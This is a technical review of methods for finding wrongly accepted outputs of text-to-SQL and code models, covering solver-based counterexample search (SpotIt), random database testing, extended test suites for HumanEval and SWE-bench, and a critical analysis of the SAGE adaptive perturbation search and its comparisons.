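Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, searched for such helpful rewordings with an evolutionary algorithm called RuleEvol. Each candidate is a short list of rules for rewriting task descriptions. One rule, for example, replaces mathematical symbols with plain English unless this would change the meaning. A language model revises the rules based on which problems the list has helped and which it has harmed. Other mutations delete a rule or merge two lists. The algorithm keeps a new list only if it solves at least one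 more problem than its parent on a fresh batch.

The final rules turned as many as 21.6% of failed LiveCodeBench problems into passes. Some of these might have passed on a second attempt without any rewording. RuleEvol could become an adversarial search if its fitness function instead rewarded rules that turn passing programs into failing ones. It already records these cases to avoid them.

*ACE* (2026) and *Code-A1* (2026) also search for failures in code models, but they leave the request unchanged and use a language model to write inputs on which the generated program gives the wrong result.

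## How can a search show that an output marked correct is wrong?

In the orders example, adding one row, a second order by customer 17, exposed the query that counted orders instead of customers. A person who knows SQL can think of that row in seconds, but a benchmark has over a thousand questions and dozens of systems answering them, so researchers have automated the search.

The search takes a gold query and a generated query that the benchmark accepted, and looks for a *counterexample*, a database on which the two return different results. Because it needs a gold query, it can check a benchmark's grading but not the answers users get in daily work.

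### Turning two queries into constraints

Klopfenstein and colleagues presented their search tool, SpotIt, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. SpotIt writes down the conditions that a counterexample must meet and passes them to an *SMT solver*, instead of trying databases at random. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and it can often prove that there are none.

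Klopfenstein and colleagues illustrate this with two short queries on a table `R`:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

Suppose that `R` has a single row with an unknown `id`, $x$. Let $a$ be the value that the first query returns, and let $\mathrm{Del}_a$ mean that it returns nothing. The first query then becomes the condition

$$(x > 1 \rightarrow (a = x \land \neg \mathrm{Del}_a)) \;\land\; (x \le 1 \rightarrow \mathrm{Del}_a)$$

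The second query becomes the same condition with $b$ in place of $a$ and 2 in place of 1. A last condition requires the two results to differ. If $x$ is 1 or less, both queries return nothing, and if it is 3 or more, both return $x$. The only solution is $x = 2$, so the counterexample is a table with one row, whose `id` is 2.

The two queries about the shop need a table with two rows. Assume for now that every order has a customer. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the customers in the two rows, and let $y_i$ be 1 if row $i$ is an order from 2025 and 0 if it isn't. In simplified form, the two counts are

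$$\texttt{COUNT(*)} = y_1 + y_2$$

$$\texttt{COUNT(DISTINCT customer\_id)} = y_1 + y_2 - y_1 y_2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(c_1 = c_2)$$

They differ only if both orders are from 2025 and the customer is the same. The solver might return this table:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2025-01-01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2025-01-01 | 0 |

The conditions would have no solution with a single row. SpotIt starts with a limit of one row per table and raises it by one until it finds a counterexample or reaches a maximum. This keeps the counterexamples small, so a person can quickly see why the queries differ.

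SpotIt builds on VeriEQL, a tool that had only limited support for dates and text. Klopfenstein and colleagues represent a date as three whole numbers, with conditions for the length of each month and for leap years, so the solver can handle a query that extracts the year from a date. This and similar additions raised the share of query pairs that the tool could translate from about 85% to about 95%.

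The translation is sometimes inexact, so SpotIt also runs both queries on each counterexample in real database software and discards the counterexample if the results agree. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed this check.

### What the search guarantees

If the solver finds no solution for tables of up to $K$ rows, the two queries are *boundedly equivalent*. For every database $D$ that fits the schema, and with $R$ ranging over its tables,

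$$\left(\forall R \in D:\; |R| \le K\right) \Rightarrow Q_1(D) = Q_2(D)$$

This result is stronger than agreement on one test database because it covers all possible contents of the small tables, but it doesn't cover larger tables. Suppose the shop manager asks which customers have placed more than ten orders, and the generator writes `HAVING COUNT(*) >= 10` instead of `> 10`. The queries differ only if some customer has exactly ten orders. SpotIt's main experiments allowed at most five rows per table. Both queries return nothing on tables that small, so with that limit SpotIt would accept the wrong query.

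Most of the differences the search found needed very few rows. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the maximum number of rows from one to seven for one system, allowing a second row exposed many more counterexamples, and allowing more than three added few. But this experiment could not detect errors that appear only with eight or more rows.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the tool models SQL. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, found pairs of queries that VeriEQL treats as equivalent even though they can return different results. In one pair, the first query calculates an average age with `AVG(age)` and the second with `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)`. For two people aged 20 and 21, SQLite returns 20.5 for the first and 20 for the second, because it drops the decimals when dividing whole numbers. MySQL returns 20.5 for both, so a single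 fixed model of SQL can't be right for both programs.

VeriEQL failed to distinguish the filter `name = 'a'` from `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'`. SpotIt handles text differently and may avoid some of these mistakes, but An and Rigger expected it to share VeriEQL's basic limitations.

If SpotIt can't translate a query or runs out of time, it keeps the benchmark's original marking. Its accuracy figures can therefore still count generated queries as correct when they differ from the gold query.

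### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. They ran SpotIt on the queries that BIRD had marked correct, which lowered the systems' accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. They then tried the counterexamples found for each system on the other systems' queries for the same question, which increased the drop to between 10.2 and 14.3 points. These ranges come from the paper's results table. Its introduction gives 11.3 to 14.2%, which matches neither.

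The best system on the official measure, CSC-32B, lost 207 of its 1,094 accepted queries, or 19%. The table shows the four systems that led the official ranking, with their rank among the ten in brackets. The last column comes from a later experiment that allowed only realistic data:

| System | Official test database | SpotIt, counterexamples shared | Realistic data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.3% (1) | 57.8% (4) | 63.4% (2) |
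| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 59.1% (1) | 63.6% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 55.0% (6) | 60.6% (5) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 59.0% (2) | 63.2% (3) |

Only two questions separate GenaSQL-2 from GenaSQL-1 under SpotIt, so the new order at the top is not very informative. The four lowest-ranked systems kept their places. Alpha-SQL's fall is the clearest change, because that system lost more accuracy than any other.

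The search was less thorough on Spider 2.0. Klopfenstein and colleagues tested two models on its 135 SQLite questions, and SpotIt found counterexamples for 16 of OmniSQL's 46 accepted queries and 8 of GPT-5's 57. But it could translate only 61% of OmniSQL's query pairs and 51% of GPT-5's. About half of the queries it couldn't translate used window functions, which calculate values such as ranks and running totals across rows.

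### Which query is wrong?

A counterexample proves that two queries disagree, but it doesn't show which one answers the question. One BIRD question asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of anti-ribonuclear protein. The column `rnp` contains `-` or `+-` for patients whose level is normal. The gold query has this filter:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The annotator wanted to exclude both `'-'` and `'+-'`, but `'+-'` is a separate condition in the SQL, and SQLite evaluates it as false. The annotator's filter therefore excludes only patients with `'-'`. The generated query uses `NOT laboratory.rnp IN ('-', '+-')`, which excludes both.

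On BIRD's own database, both queries return 28 August 1989. SpotIt's counterexample has one patient, with the value `+-`. The gold query returns that patient's date of birth, and the generated query correctly returns nothing. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from the gold query here, so a strict comparison would have marked the generated query wrong even though it is correct.

Klopfenstein and colleagues examined the counterexamples for a random 50 of CSC-32B's queries. The main cause was an error in the generated query in 26% of cases and an ambiguous question in 10%. That leaves 64% in which the gold query was faulty, which fits the high rate of faults that Jin and colleagues found in their audit of BIRD.

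If 19% of the CSC-32B queries that BIRD accepts disagree with the gold query, and 26% of those are wrong, then roughly 5% of the accepted queries are wrong. With a sample of only 50, the true figure could easily be between 3% and 7%. The estimate also leaves out any generated query that is wrong in the same way as the gold query, because no database would make the two return different results.

Agreement between systems helps identify faulty gold queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but disagreed with the gold query on some counterexample. The gold query was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the generated queries were wrong in 2.

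### Databases that would never exist

SpotIt can fill a table with any values the schema allows. In its counterexample, the patient was born in the year 1000, and many text columns contain the string "2147483648". Odd values like these don't matter if the queries would also differ on ordinary data, but some queries differ only on data that a real database would never contain.

Missing values are a common cause. SQL marks them as `NULL`, and `COUNT` skips them when it counts a particular column. One BIRD question asks for the most common type of chemical bond. The gold query counts the bonds' identifiers and the generated query counts their types. The two can disagree if a bond has no type, but every bond in BIRD's data has one.

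To exclude such cases, Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) developed *SpotIt+*, which first derives rules from the benchmark's test database. A rule might limit a numeric column to a range, limit a categorical column to certain values or forbid missing values in a column. GPT-5.1 then removes or loosens rules that probably hold only by chance. It kept 1,916 of the 6,264 rules.

This second step matters when a rule would hide a real error. One question asks about districts where the average income is more than 8,000 but no more than 9,000. The gold query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8,000. Incomes in the test database start at 8,110, so a rule limiting incomes to the observed range would have excluded 8,000, the only value that reveals the mistake. GPT-5.1 widened the range, and SpotIt+ found the counterexample.

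With these rules, which require the data to look realistic, the ten systems scored an average of 7.4 percentage points lower than on the official measure. In the same experiment without the rules, they scored 10.4 points lower, so the rules removed nearly a third of the gap.

Whether those differences matter depends on a company's future data. If the shop starts accepting orders from guests without an account, `customer_id` will be `NULL` for these orders. If the table holds a single guest order, `COUNT(*)` returns 1 and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` returns 0. A rule based on last year's orders would exclude this case.

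### Building databases without modelling all of SQL

Older methods generate databases at random instead of using the solver. For each gold query, Zhong and colleagues wanted a small set of databases that would expose most wrong queries, whichever model wrote them. They couldn't know the wrong queries in advance, so they created *neighbour queries* by changing one detail of the gold query, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name. For the shop manager's question, the neighbours include a query without `DISTINCT` and one with a different end date.

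If $g$ is the gold query and $N_g$ the set of its neighbours, the aim is to find the smallest set of databases $S_g$ such that

$$\forall q \in N_g \;\; \exists w \in S_g: \; [\![g]\!]_w \neq [\![q]\!]_w$$

The program generates random databases and keeps one only if it makes the gold query and a neighbour return different results, and no earlier database did so for that neighbour. The neighbour without `DISTINCT` returns a different result only if the database has a repeat customer, so the program has to keep such a database to tell the two queries apart. That database also shows that the query with `COUNT(*)` is wrong.

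Each gold query in Spider had 94 neighbours on average. A single database separated 95% of them from the gold query, and 1,000 random databases separated over 99%. Building the database collections took about a week on 16 processors, but testing a new model afterwards required only running its queries.

The method is weaker on errors that don't resemble any neighbour. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the players with the highest rating. A wrong query sorts the players by rating and returns only the first, so it fails if two players share the top rating. Zhong and colleagues draw most numbers at random from about $2^{64}$ possible values, which makes a tie extremely unlikely.

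To create such cases deliberately, ParSEval converts a query into a *logical plan*, the sequence of operations needed to answer it, such as filtering, joining and grouping. It lists the possible outcomes of each operation and uses a solver to find rows that produce them. For example, a filter should accept some rows and reject others, a join should have rows with and without a match, and an operation that removes duplicates should receive some.

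For the manager's gold query, this requires an order from 2025, an order from another year and a customer who ordered twice in 2025. Those rows show that the row-counting query is wrong, even if nobody anticipated the mistake.

Chen and colleagues report that ParSEval exposed at least 8% more wrong queries than earlier methods based on test databases and ran 21 times faster. A second paper called *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) added settings that let testers choose which assumptions the data must satisfy. In its example, one query counts schools by name and another by identification code, so their results differ if a school's name is missing. The tester can forbid missing names and check whether the results still differ.

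An and Rigger return to random databases but choose the values much more carefully. Their tool, SQLWitness, starts with only two ordinary values and `NULL` for each data type. It adds any values that appear in the two queries and, for numbers and dates, their immediate neighbours. If a query selects people aged 20 or over, the tool adds 19, 20 and 21. With so few values, repeated values, including ties, are common.

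SQLWitness runs both queries in the real database software, so every difference it reports is one that the software actually produces. Its tables start with at most one row and grow. After each round, it checks whether the conditions in the queries have had a new outcome, such as the first row for which "aged 20 or over" is false. If $k$ rounds in a row bring nothing new, it estimates the chance that the next one will as

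$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{1}{k+2}$$

It stops when this falls below 0.05, which takes 19 rounds. On average, a pair of queries took 0.12 seconds.

An and Rigger compared the tools on Spider and BIRD, where at least one of SQLWitness, ParSEval and VeriEQL separated 1,111 pairs of queries. The table gives the share that each tool found for some of the types of difference:

| Difference between the queries | Pairs | SQLWitness | ParSEval | VeriEQL |
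|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 266 | 95.9% | 79.7% | 58.6% |
| Missing values | 180 | 96.7% | 60.6% | 48.9% |
| `DISTINCT` | 108 | 91.7% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| Text | 51 | 88.2% | 76.5% | 13.7% |
| Arbitrary choice between equal rows | 16 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 75.0% |

These rates are too high if all three tools missed some differences. An and Rigger also built the winning tool, and they gave VeriEQL only one minute per pair and two rows per table. Speed results depend heavily on such settings. Chen and colleagues found ParSEval seven times faster than solver-based verification, but An and Rigger found it slightly slower than VeriEQL.

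In ten runs, SQLWitness never found 50 of the 1,111 differences. In 18 of these cases, it lacked a necessary value. For example, sorting places by longitude gives the same order as sorting them by absolute longitude unless some longitudes are negative, and SQLWitness had no negative numbers to use. Another 21 cases needed a precise combination of values that it didn't generate, and the last 11 depended on the order of row insertion. A solver can compute the values it needs, so An and Rigger suggest running the fast random search first, then a solver on the remaining pairs.

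### More inputs for programs

For program code, the search looks for an input instead of a database. EvalPlus, introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, compares each generated program with a reference program that is supposed to be correct. ChatGPT writes a few dozen inputs for each HumanEval problem. EvalPlus then produces many more by *type-aware mutation*, which changes each input according to its data type, for example by adding 1 to a whole number or by removing or repeating an item in a list. Written conditions exclude invalid inputs, and the reference program supplies the expected output for the rest.

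Suppose one input for `customers_in_2025` contains two orders from 2025, one by customer 17 and one by customer 18. Adding 1 to the first customer's number makes both orders belong to customer 18. The reference program now returns 1, but the faulty function still returns 2.

With the extra tests, GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Across the 26 models tested, the largest drops in pass@k ranged from 19% to 29%, depending on $k$. Two open models that had scored below ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it on the extended ones. EvalPlus also exposed defects in HumanEval's reference programs for 11% of the problems. As with gold queries, a disagreement with the reference could mean that the reference was wrong.

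A slow or subtly wrong program can also pass in a programming contest if the tests are small. *HardTests* (2025) used language models to write more demanding tests for contest problems. The share of accepted programs that were correct was 11.3 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and up to 40 points higher on the harder problems.

### Patches that only seem to fix the bug

A SWE-bench patch is harder to check because it changes part of a large codebase, and a tester has no single function whose output can be compared. In *UTBoost* (2025), a language model reads the bug report and the code and writes additional tests. The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly accepted. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and changed 11 ranks.

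*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compares the model's patch more directly with the developers' fix. Its tool, PatchDiff, generates tests on which the two behave differently, and it found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. The researchers inspected these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong, which is about 8% of all accepted patches. Many of the others differed from the fix only in behavior that the bug report didn't specify. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a similar proportion for SQL, where 26% of disagreements were clear errors by the model.

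The study also found that SWE-bench doesn't run all of a project's existing tests on each patch. When the researchers ran the developers' full test suite, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

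## Does adaptive search find more than a fixed suite?

SAGE exposed failures in about one and a half times as many cases as a search with a fixed catalogue. However, SAGE had up to 21 attempts per case, while the fixed-catalogue search seems to have had only three, so the comparison doesn't show how much of SAGE's advantage came from adapting to earlier results.

### Exposure rate and attempts per discovery

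Wang and colleagues rely mainly on two measures. Let $D$ be the set of cases that the target model originally solved, and $D_{\text{exposed}}$ the cases for which the search finds at least one valid perturbation that makes the model fail. The *exposure rate* is

$$\text{exposure rate} = \frac{|D_{\text{exposed}}|}{|D|}$$

*Attempts per discovery* measures how much work it takes to find a new failure. If $m$ attempts lead to $n$ distinct failures, it is

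$$\text{attempts per discovery} = \frac{m}{\max(n, 1)}$$

The maximum only prevents a division by zero when the search finds nothing. Failures with the same root cause count once, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether two failures shared a cause.

Suppose a search makes 60 attempts on ten questions from the shop manager and causes twelve failures, spread over seven of the questions. The exposure rate is then 70%. In five of the failures, the generator left out `DISTINCT`, and the other seven failures each have a different cause. That makes eight distinct failures, so the search needed 7.5 attempts per discovery.

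A case counts as exposed once the model fails on one perturbation, even if it handles all the others correctly. The exposure rate therefore never falls as a search continues, so comparing two methods by it is fair only if both get the same number of attempts.

### SAGE against a fixed catalogue

The baseline runs the same kind of search as SAGE but never adds to the initial catalogue of failure types from the fixed suites.

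| Benchmark | Target model | Exposure rate, fixed | Exposure rate, SAGE | Attempts per discovery, fixed | Attempts per discovery, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Gemma-3 | 54.07% | 84.45% | 7.73 | 5.08 |
| BIRD | Inf-rl-qwen | 45.84% | 68.95% | 9.81 | 7.27 |
| BIRD | OmniSQL | 52.06% | 77.53% | 7.09 | 5.47 |
| BIRD | Average | 50.66% | 76.98% | 8.21 | 5.94 |
| Spider | Gemma-3 | 52.16% | 66.32% | 10.95 | 7.85 |
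| Spider | Inf-rl-qwen | 27.12% | 48.07% | 19.97 | 12.93 |
| Spider | OmniSQL | 40.10% | 60.97% | 10.60 | 8.15 |
| Spider | Average | 39.79% | 58.45% | 13.84 | 9.64 |

SAGE did better on both measures in all six comparisons. Its exposure rate was 14 to 30 percentage points higher, a difference far too large to be chance with over 800 cases per comparison. Inf-rl-qwen, the model with the highest original accuracy, was also the hardest to mislead.

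In the baseline, a language model still writes new perturbations for every case, so it isn't a fixed suite in the usual sense. *OmniSQL* (2025), which introduced one of the three target models, includes tests on two suites that are fixed, Spider-Syn and the similar Spider-Realistic. Spider-Syn has one new version of each question, so the model has only one chance to fail on it, whereas a search can try more versions and succeeds if the model fails on any of them.

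This difference alone can make a search look much more effective. On Dr.Spider, the best model in *VCoT-SQL* lost only 8.8 percentage points of accuracy, but that is an average over individual perturbations. If each perturbation independently broke 10% of a model's correct answers, 21 attempts per case would expose a failure in 89% of those cases. A fair comparison would give the search and the suite the same number of perturbations per case, and count a case as exposed by either method if any of that method's perturbations caused a failure. Nobody seems to have done this for SAGE's target models.

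### Which changes cause failures

For Gemma-3 on BIRD, Wang and colleagues also ran searches that could change only one part of the input:

| Part changed | Exposure rate | Attempts per discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Question and hint | 73.75% | 5.54 |
| Descriptions of relevant columns | 51.15% | 8.90 |
| Descriptions of irrelevant columns | 48.12% | 10.84 |
| All three | 84.45% | 5.08 |

Rewording the question was much more effective than changing the schema descriptions. Surprisingly, new descriptions of irrelevant columns changed almost half the answers, although random variation in the model's output may account for some of these failures. The published instructions also describe these columns as relevant, so it is unclear which descriptions the rewriter changed.

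The searches again had different limits on attempts. According to the pseudocode, a search restricted to one part gets at most nine attempts per case, three in each round, while the full search gets 21. Wang and colleagues attribute the full search's better results to the greater variety of failures it can learn from, but the extra attempts could also explain its higher exposure rate.

### More attempts or a better catalogue?

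The clearest sign of an unequal comparison comes from an experiment with the number of rounds, again for Gemma-3 on BIRD. The number of exposed cases in this table follows from the exposure rate and the 823 cases that the model had solved:

| Rounds | Maximum attempts per case | Cases exposed | Exposure rate | Attempts per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 445 | 54.07% | 7.73 |
| 2 | 12 | 597 | 72.54% | 5.68 |
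| 3 | 21 | 695 | 84.45% | 5.08 |

The first row matches the fixed catalogue's result to two decimal places in exposure rate, attempts per discovery and accuracy after the search (24.64%). This makes sense if the baseline ran for one round, because SAGE's catalogue doesn't change during the first round.

The main results compare this baseline with three rounds of SAGE. For Gemma-3 on BIRD, SAGE's entire lead of 30 percentage points comes from rounds two and three, which gave it up to 18 more attempts per case. The paper doesn't report how many rounds the baseline ran. It gives results by round only for this combination, so readers can't check the other five comparisons in the same way.

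The additional attempts could have made a large difference even without a better catalogue. Three attempts exposed 54% of the cases. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 23%, then 21 attempts would expose more than 99% of the cases. Some cases are harder than others, so a fixed catalogue would expose fewer, but it might still come close to SAGE's 84% or even match it.

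Wang and colleagues argue that the catalogue helps, because the number of attempts per discovery fell from 7.73 to 5.08 as the search went on. It would normally be expected to rise, since the easiest failures turn up first. However, from round two SAGE also tries every remaining hypothesis on the question, which is the most productive part to change, instead of only one per case. That could make the search more efficient even if the catalogue stayed the same.

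The results offer weak evidence that the catalogue improved. If the three rows come from a single search, round two exposed 152 of the 378 cases that had survived round one, or 40%. Round three, with the same number of attempts per case, exposed 98 of the remaining 226, or 43%. The share should have fallen, because the remaining cases had already survived up to 12 attempts. New catalogue entries may explain why it didn't, but with so few cases it could also be chance.

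Running the fixed catalogue for three rounds would settle the question, because both searches would then have the same limit on attempts and any remaining difference would come from updating the catalogue.

### Searching with another model's catalogue

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a catalogue from a search on one model helps to find failures in another. The table shows how many percentage points each catalogue added to the exposure rate of the fixed one. The paper doesn't name the benchmark, but the numbers correspond to whole numbers of BIRD cases:

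| Catalogue from | Tested on Gemma-3 | Tested on Inf-rl-qwen | Tested on OmniSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | +18.47 | +25.23 | +13.61 |
| Inf-rl-qwen | +18.23 | +10.91 | +12.27 |
| OmniSQL | +16.89 | +25.69 | +15.16 |

If all these searches had the same budget as the baseline, the table would estimate the catalogue's value better than the main results do. A model's own catalogue added 10.91 to 18.47 points, or 14.8 on average, while SAGE's average lead on BIRD was 26.3 points. The catalogue would then account for a little over half of that lead.

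But the searches may not have had the same budget. The 18.47 points for Gemma-3 exactly match the difference between one and two rounds in the earlier table (72.54 − 54.07). This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the number is SAGE's result after two rounds, which includes up to nine additional attempts per case. The paper says only that the searches used the same evaluation framework. One of the gains is also uncertain, because the text gives 13.74 points for OmniSQL's catalogue on Gemma-3 and the figure gives 16.89.

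On Inf-rl-qwen, the model's own catalogue added only 10.91 points, while the catalogues from the other two models added over 25. OmniSQL's catalogue brought the exposure rate to 71.5%, higher than the 69% that SAGE reached in its full search on Inf-rl-qwen. Inf-rl-qwen's catalogue may have been less useful because the model failed less often, which left SAGE fewer failures to describe. A catalogue doesn't seem to work best on the model it came from, probably because the entries describe mistakes that many models make. If so, testers could build a catalogue on a cheap model and use it on an expensive one.

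Wang and colleagues ran a one-round search on GPT-4o with Gemma-3's catalogue, apparently on BIRD. The exposure rate was 65.80%, with 5.35 attempts per discovery, and accuracy fell from 65.38% to 22.36%.

This is the best evidence that a learned catalogue helps. The search had at most three attempts per case, and with the same limit, the fixed catalogue exposed only 54% of the cases for Gemma-3. But the researchers didn't run the fixed catalogue on GPT-4o, so GPT-4o may just be easier to mislead.

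### Accuracy figures that don't fit the exposure rates

The paper also gives each model's accuracy after the search. This figure adds no new information if a question counts as correct only when the model solved it originally and the search didn't expose it. It then follows from the original accuracy and the exposure rate:

$$\text{accuracy after} = \text{accuracy before} \times (1 - \text{exposure rate})$$

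For SAGE on Gemma-3 and BIRD, this gives 53.65% × (1 − 0.8445) = 8.34%, which is the reported figure. All the other BIRD results and the one for GPT-4o match too. On Spider, three of the six results match to within 0.2 percentage points, and the other three don't:

| Search on Spider | Reported accuracy after | Accuracy implied by the exposure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, fixed catalogue | 48.36% | 39.00% |
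| Gemma-3, SAGE | 12.38% | 27.46% |
| Inf-rl-qwen, SAGE | 56.19% | 45.55% |

A third measure in the paper fits the reported accuracies better than the implied ones. It weights each correct query by its speed relative to the gold query. After every search on Spider, this measure is between 1.26 and 1.30 times the reported accuracy, whereas it would range from 0.57 to 1.59 times the implied accuracy for these three searches.

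SAGE finds more failures than the baseline whether the exposure rates or the accuracies are right, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which are used. On Spider, its lead for Gemma-3 is 14 percentage points by exposure rate and 44 by accuracy, while for Inf-rl-qwen it is 21 by exposure rate and 9 by accuracy. The BIRD results are more reliable in this respect.

### Are the failures new?

An adaptive search could be worthwhile even if it exposed no more failures than a fixed suite, provided it found kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures that SAGE found into six established categories and a group of "novel patterns". The established categories are misinterpreted questions, misunderstood columns, wrong relationships between tables, aggregation errors, misinterpreted constraints and syntax errors. The novel patterns make up about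 10% of the failures for Gemma-3 and 11% for the other two models.

The researchers divided the novel patterns into seven types, using a combination of manual inspection and reclassification:

- misinterpreting the schema
- "syntactic overfitting"
- not giving priority to explicit evidence
- overconfidence
- fragile text matching
- erratic self-correction
- relying too much on inferences about time

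The paper names these types but doesn't define them or give an example of each. It describes the first two as the most notable.

Some of these failure types don't look new. Dr.Spider already has a test set in which the question writes a stored value differently from the database, which tests text matching. The first type also overlaps with established categories. For example, one generator left out `DISTINCT` because the schema called `customer_id` a unique ID. It misinterpreted the schema, misunderstood a column and made an aggregation error, so the failure's category depends on who sorts it. The paper doesn't report whether several people sorted the failures the same way.

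The paper also gives no breakdown for the baseline. The baseline's rewriter can write any perturbation, so it may have caused "novel" failures too. The breakdown the paper does give therefore doesn't show that updating the catalogue leads to new kinds of failure.

On this evidence, SAGE mostly finds more examples of familiar mistakes. These can still be useful because they show which wordings cause trouble, which a developer can't learn from a category as broad as "misinterpreted question".

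### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers have dealt with the same problems in studying *fuzzers*, programs that feed large numbers of random or mutated inputs to other software to make it crash. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems with the experiments in every one. They then ran two fuzzers, AFL and its successor AFLFast, for more than 50,000 hours of processor time to see whether such problems lead to wrong conclusions.

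Methods need to be compared at equal budgets, and the result can depend on the size of the budget. On the program `nm`, AFL was significantly ahead after 6 hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24. A single total can hide this kind of reversal, so for text-to-SQL it would help to plot each method's exposure rate against the number of attempts.

The comparison also needs simpler methods as baselines. For SAGE, these would use the same rewriter and checker, so that only the catalogue differs:

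| Catalogue | Maximum attempts per case | Exposure rate for Gemma-3 on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 | 54.07% |
| Updated after each round | 21 | 84.45% |
| Fixed | 21 | Not reported |
| None (random rewriting) | 21 | Not reported |

Comparing the second and third rows would show what the updates contribute, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether the failure types from the fixed suites help. Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random testing given equal time, and STELLAR found more failures, so feedback from earlier tests can help in other applications.

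Distinct causes are hard to count because one bug can produce many crashes that look different. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed one program and that AFL's usual method classed as different. They applied the developers' later patches one at a time to see which crashes each patch prevented, and nine patches prevented all of the crashes. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, but it was only slightly more likely to find additional bugs.

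Language models don't have patches that each remove one mistake, so this method doesn't apply to them directly. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) avoids the problem by using 42 test programs that each contain a single known bug and measuring how long a fuzzer takes to trigger it. A text-to-SQL equivalent would need target models with known weaknesses. For example, a developer could train a model to ignore `DISTINCT` whenever the schema marks a column as unique, and then measure how many attempts each search needs to find the flaw.

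Finally, each search should run several times, because its results depend partly on chance. In one run on `nm`, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. The medians over 30 runs reversed that order, with about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* also uses 30 runs by default. Wang and colleagues give one figure per search and no range. The lack of a range hardly matters for a lead of 30 percentage points, but it does for smaller differences, such as the two more cases out of 823 that Gemma-3's own catalogue exposed than the one from Inf-rl-qwen.

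The starting point can matter as much as the method. In tests by Klees and colleagues, AFLFast found over 1,000 crashing inputs in `nm` when it started from an empty file. Starting from a small valid file, it found 24 and AFL found 23. SAGE always starts from the same catalogue of failure types, so it is unclear how well it would do with a different one.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published an adaptive search for wrong text-to-SQL answers on a leading model from 2026. There are results from predefined changes, though. *Same Data, Different Schemas* put the same data into ten different table structures and asked each model 15 questions about each of them. It measured how often two structures led to the same answer, averaged over all pairs:

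| Model family | Social media database | Retail database |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The retail tests used some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and less ambiguous questions, which may be why agreement was higher.

Some disagreements were clear errors. One structure stored live streams in the same table as other live content that had no host. When asked who had hosted the most live streams, Gemini wrote a query that ranked `NULL` first, with 2,000 streams. Other disagreements were more debatable. When asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude left out streams without clips in one structure and listed them with a zero in another.

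Agreement between pairs also makes models look worse than they are. If a model answers a question correctly for seven of the ten structures and gives a different wrong answer for each of the other three, its answers agree in only 47% of pairs. Still, these results show that recent models can fail on changes that SAGE doesn't test.

A search over data also finds errors in a recent model. *SynSQL* (2026) requires a query to give the right result on several generated databases instead of one. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 8 to 14 percentage points under this requirement, depending on which method and model generated the databases.

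## How many of the failures found are genuine?

Not every failure that SAGE reports is a genuine fault in the target model. The rewrite may have changed which answer is correct. The model may have made a chance error that it could also have made on the original request. Or it may have failed on wording that no user would write. A wrong gold query can also cause a false failure, when the model repeats the benchmark's mistake on the original request but answers the rewrite correctly.

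Wang and colleagues don't report what share of SAGE's failures is genuine, but their figures allow some rough limits.

### Rewrites that change the right answer

Suppose SAGE's rewriter turns the shop manager's question into "How much customer traffic did we have in 2025?" and the checker accepts it. The target model counts the orders in the five-row table and returns 4. The gold result is 3, so SAGE records a failure, although the number of orders is a reasonable answer to the new question.

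To measure how reliable the checker is, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 100 rewrites from the experiments on Gemma-3. Three annotators with text-to-SQL expertise saw the original and rewritten questions, the gold answer and the schema. They judged whether each rewrite kept the question's meaning and whether it was realistic. The checker's accuracy against the majority verdicts was 89.3%.

With only 100 cases, the true accuracy could be from about 81% to 94%. The reported accuracy also has an odd decimal, since one majority verdict per case should give a whole percentage. The decimal would fit an average over the annotators' separate verdicts (268 of 300). More importantly, the figure combines two errors with different consequences. If the checker accepts a faulty rewrite, SAGE may report a false failure, but if it rejects a good one, SAGE only wastes an attempt. The paper doesn't report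 how often each error occurred.

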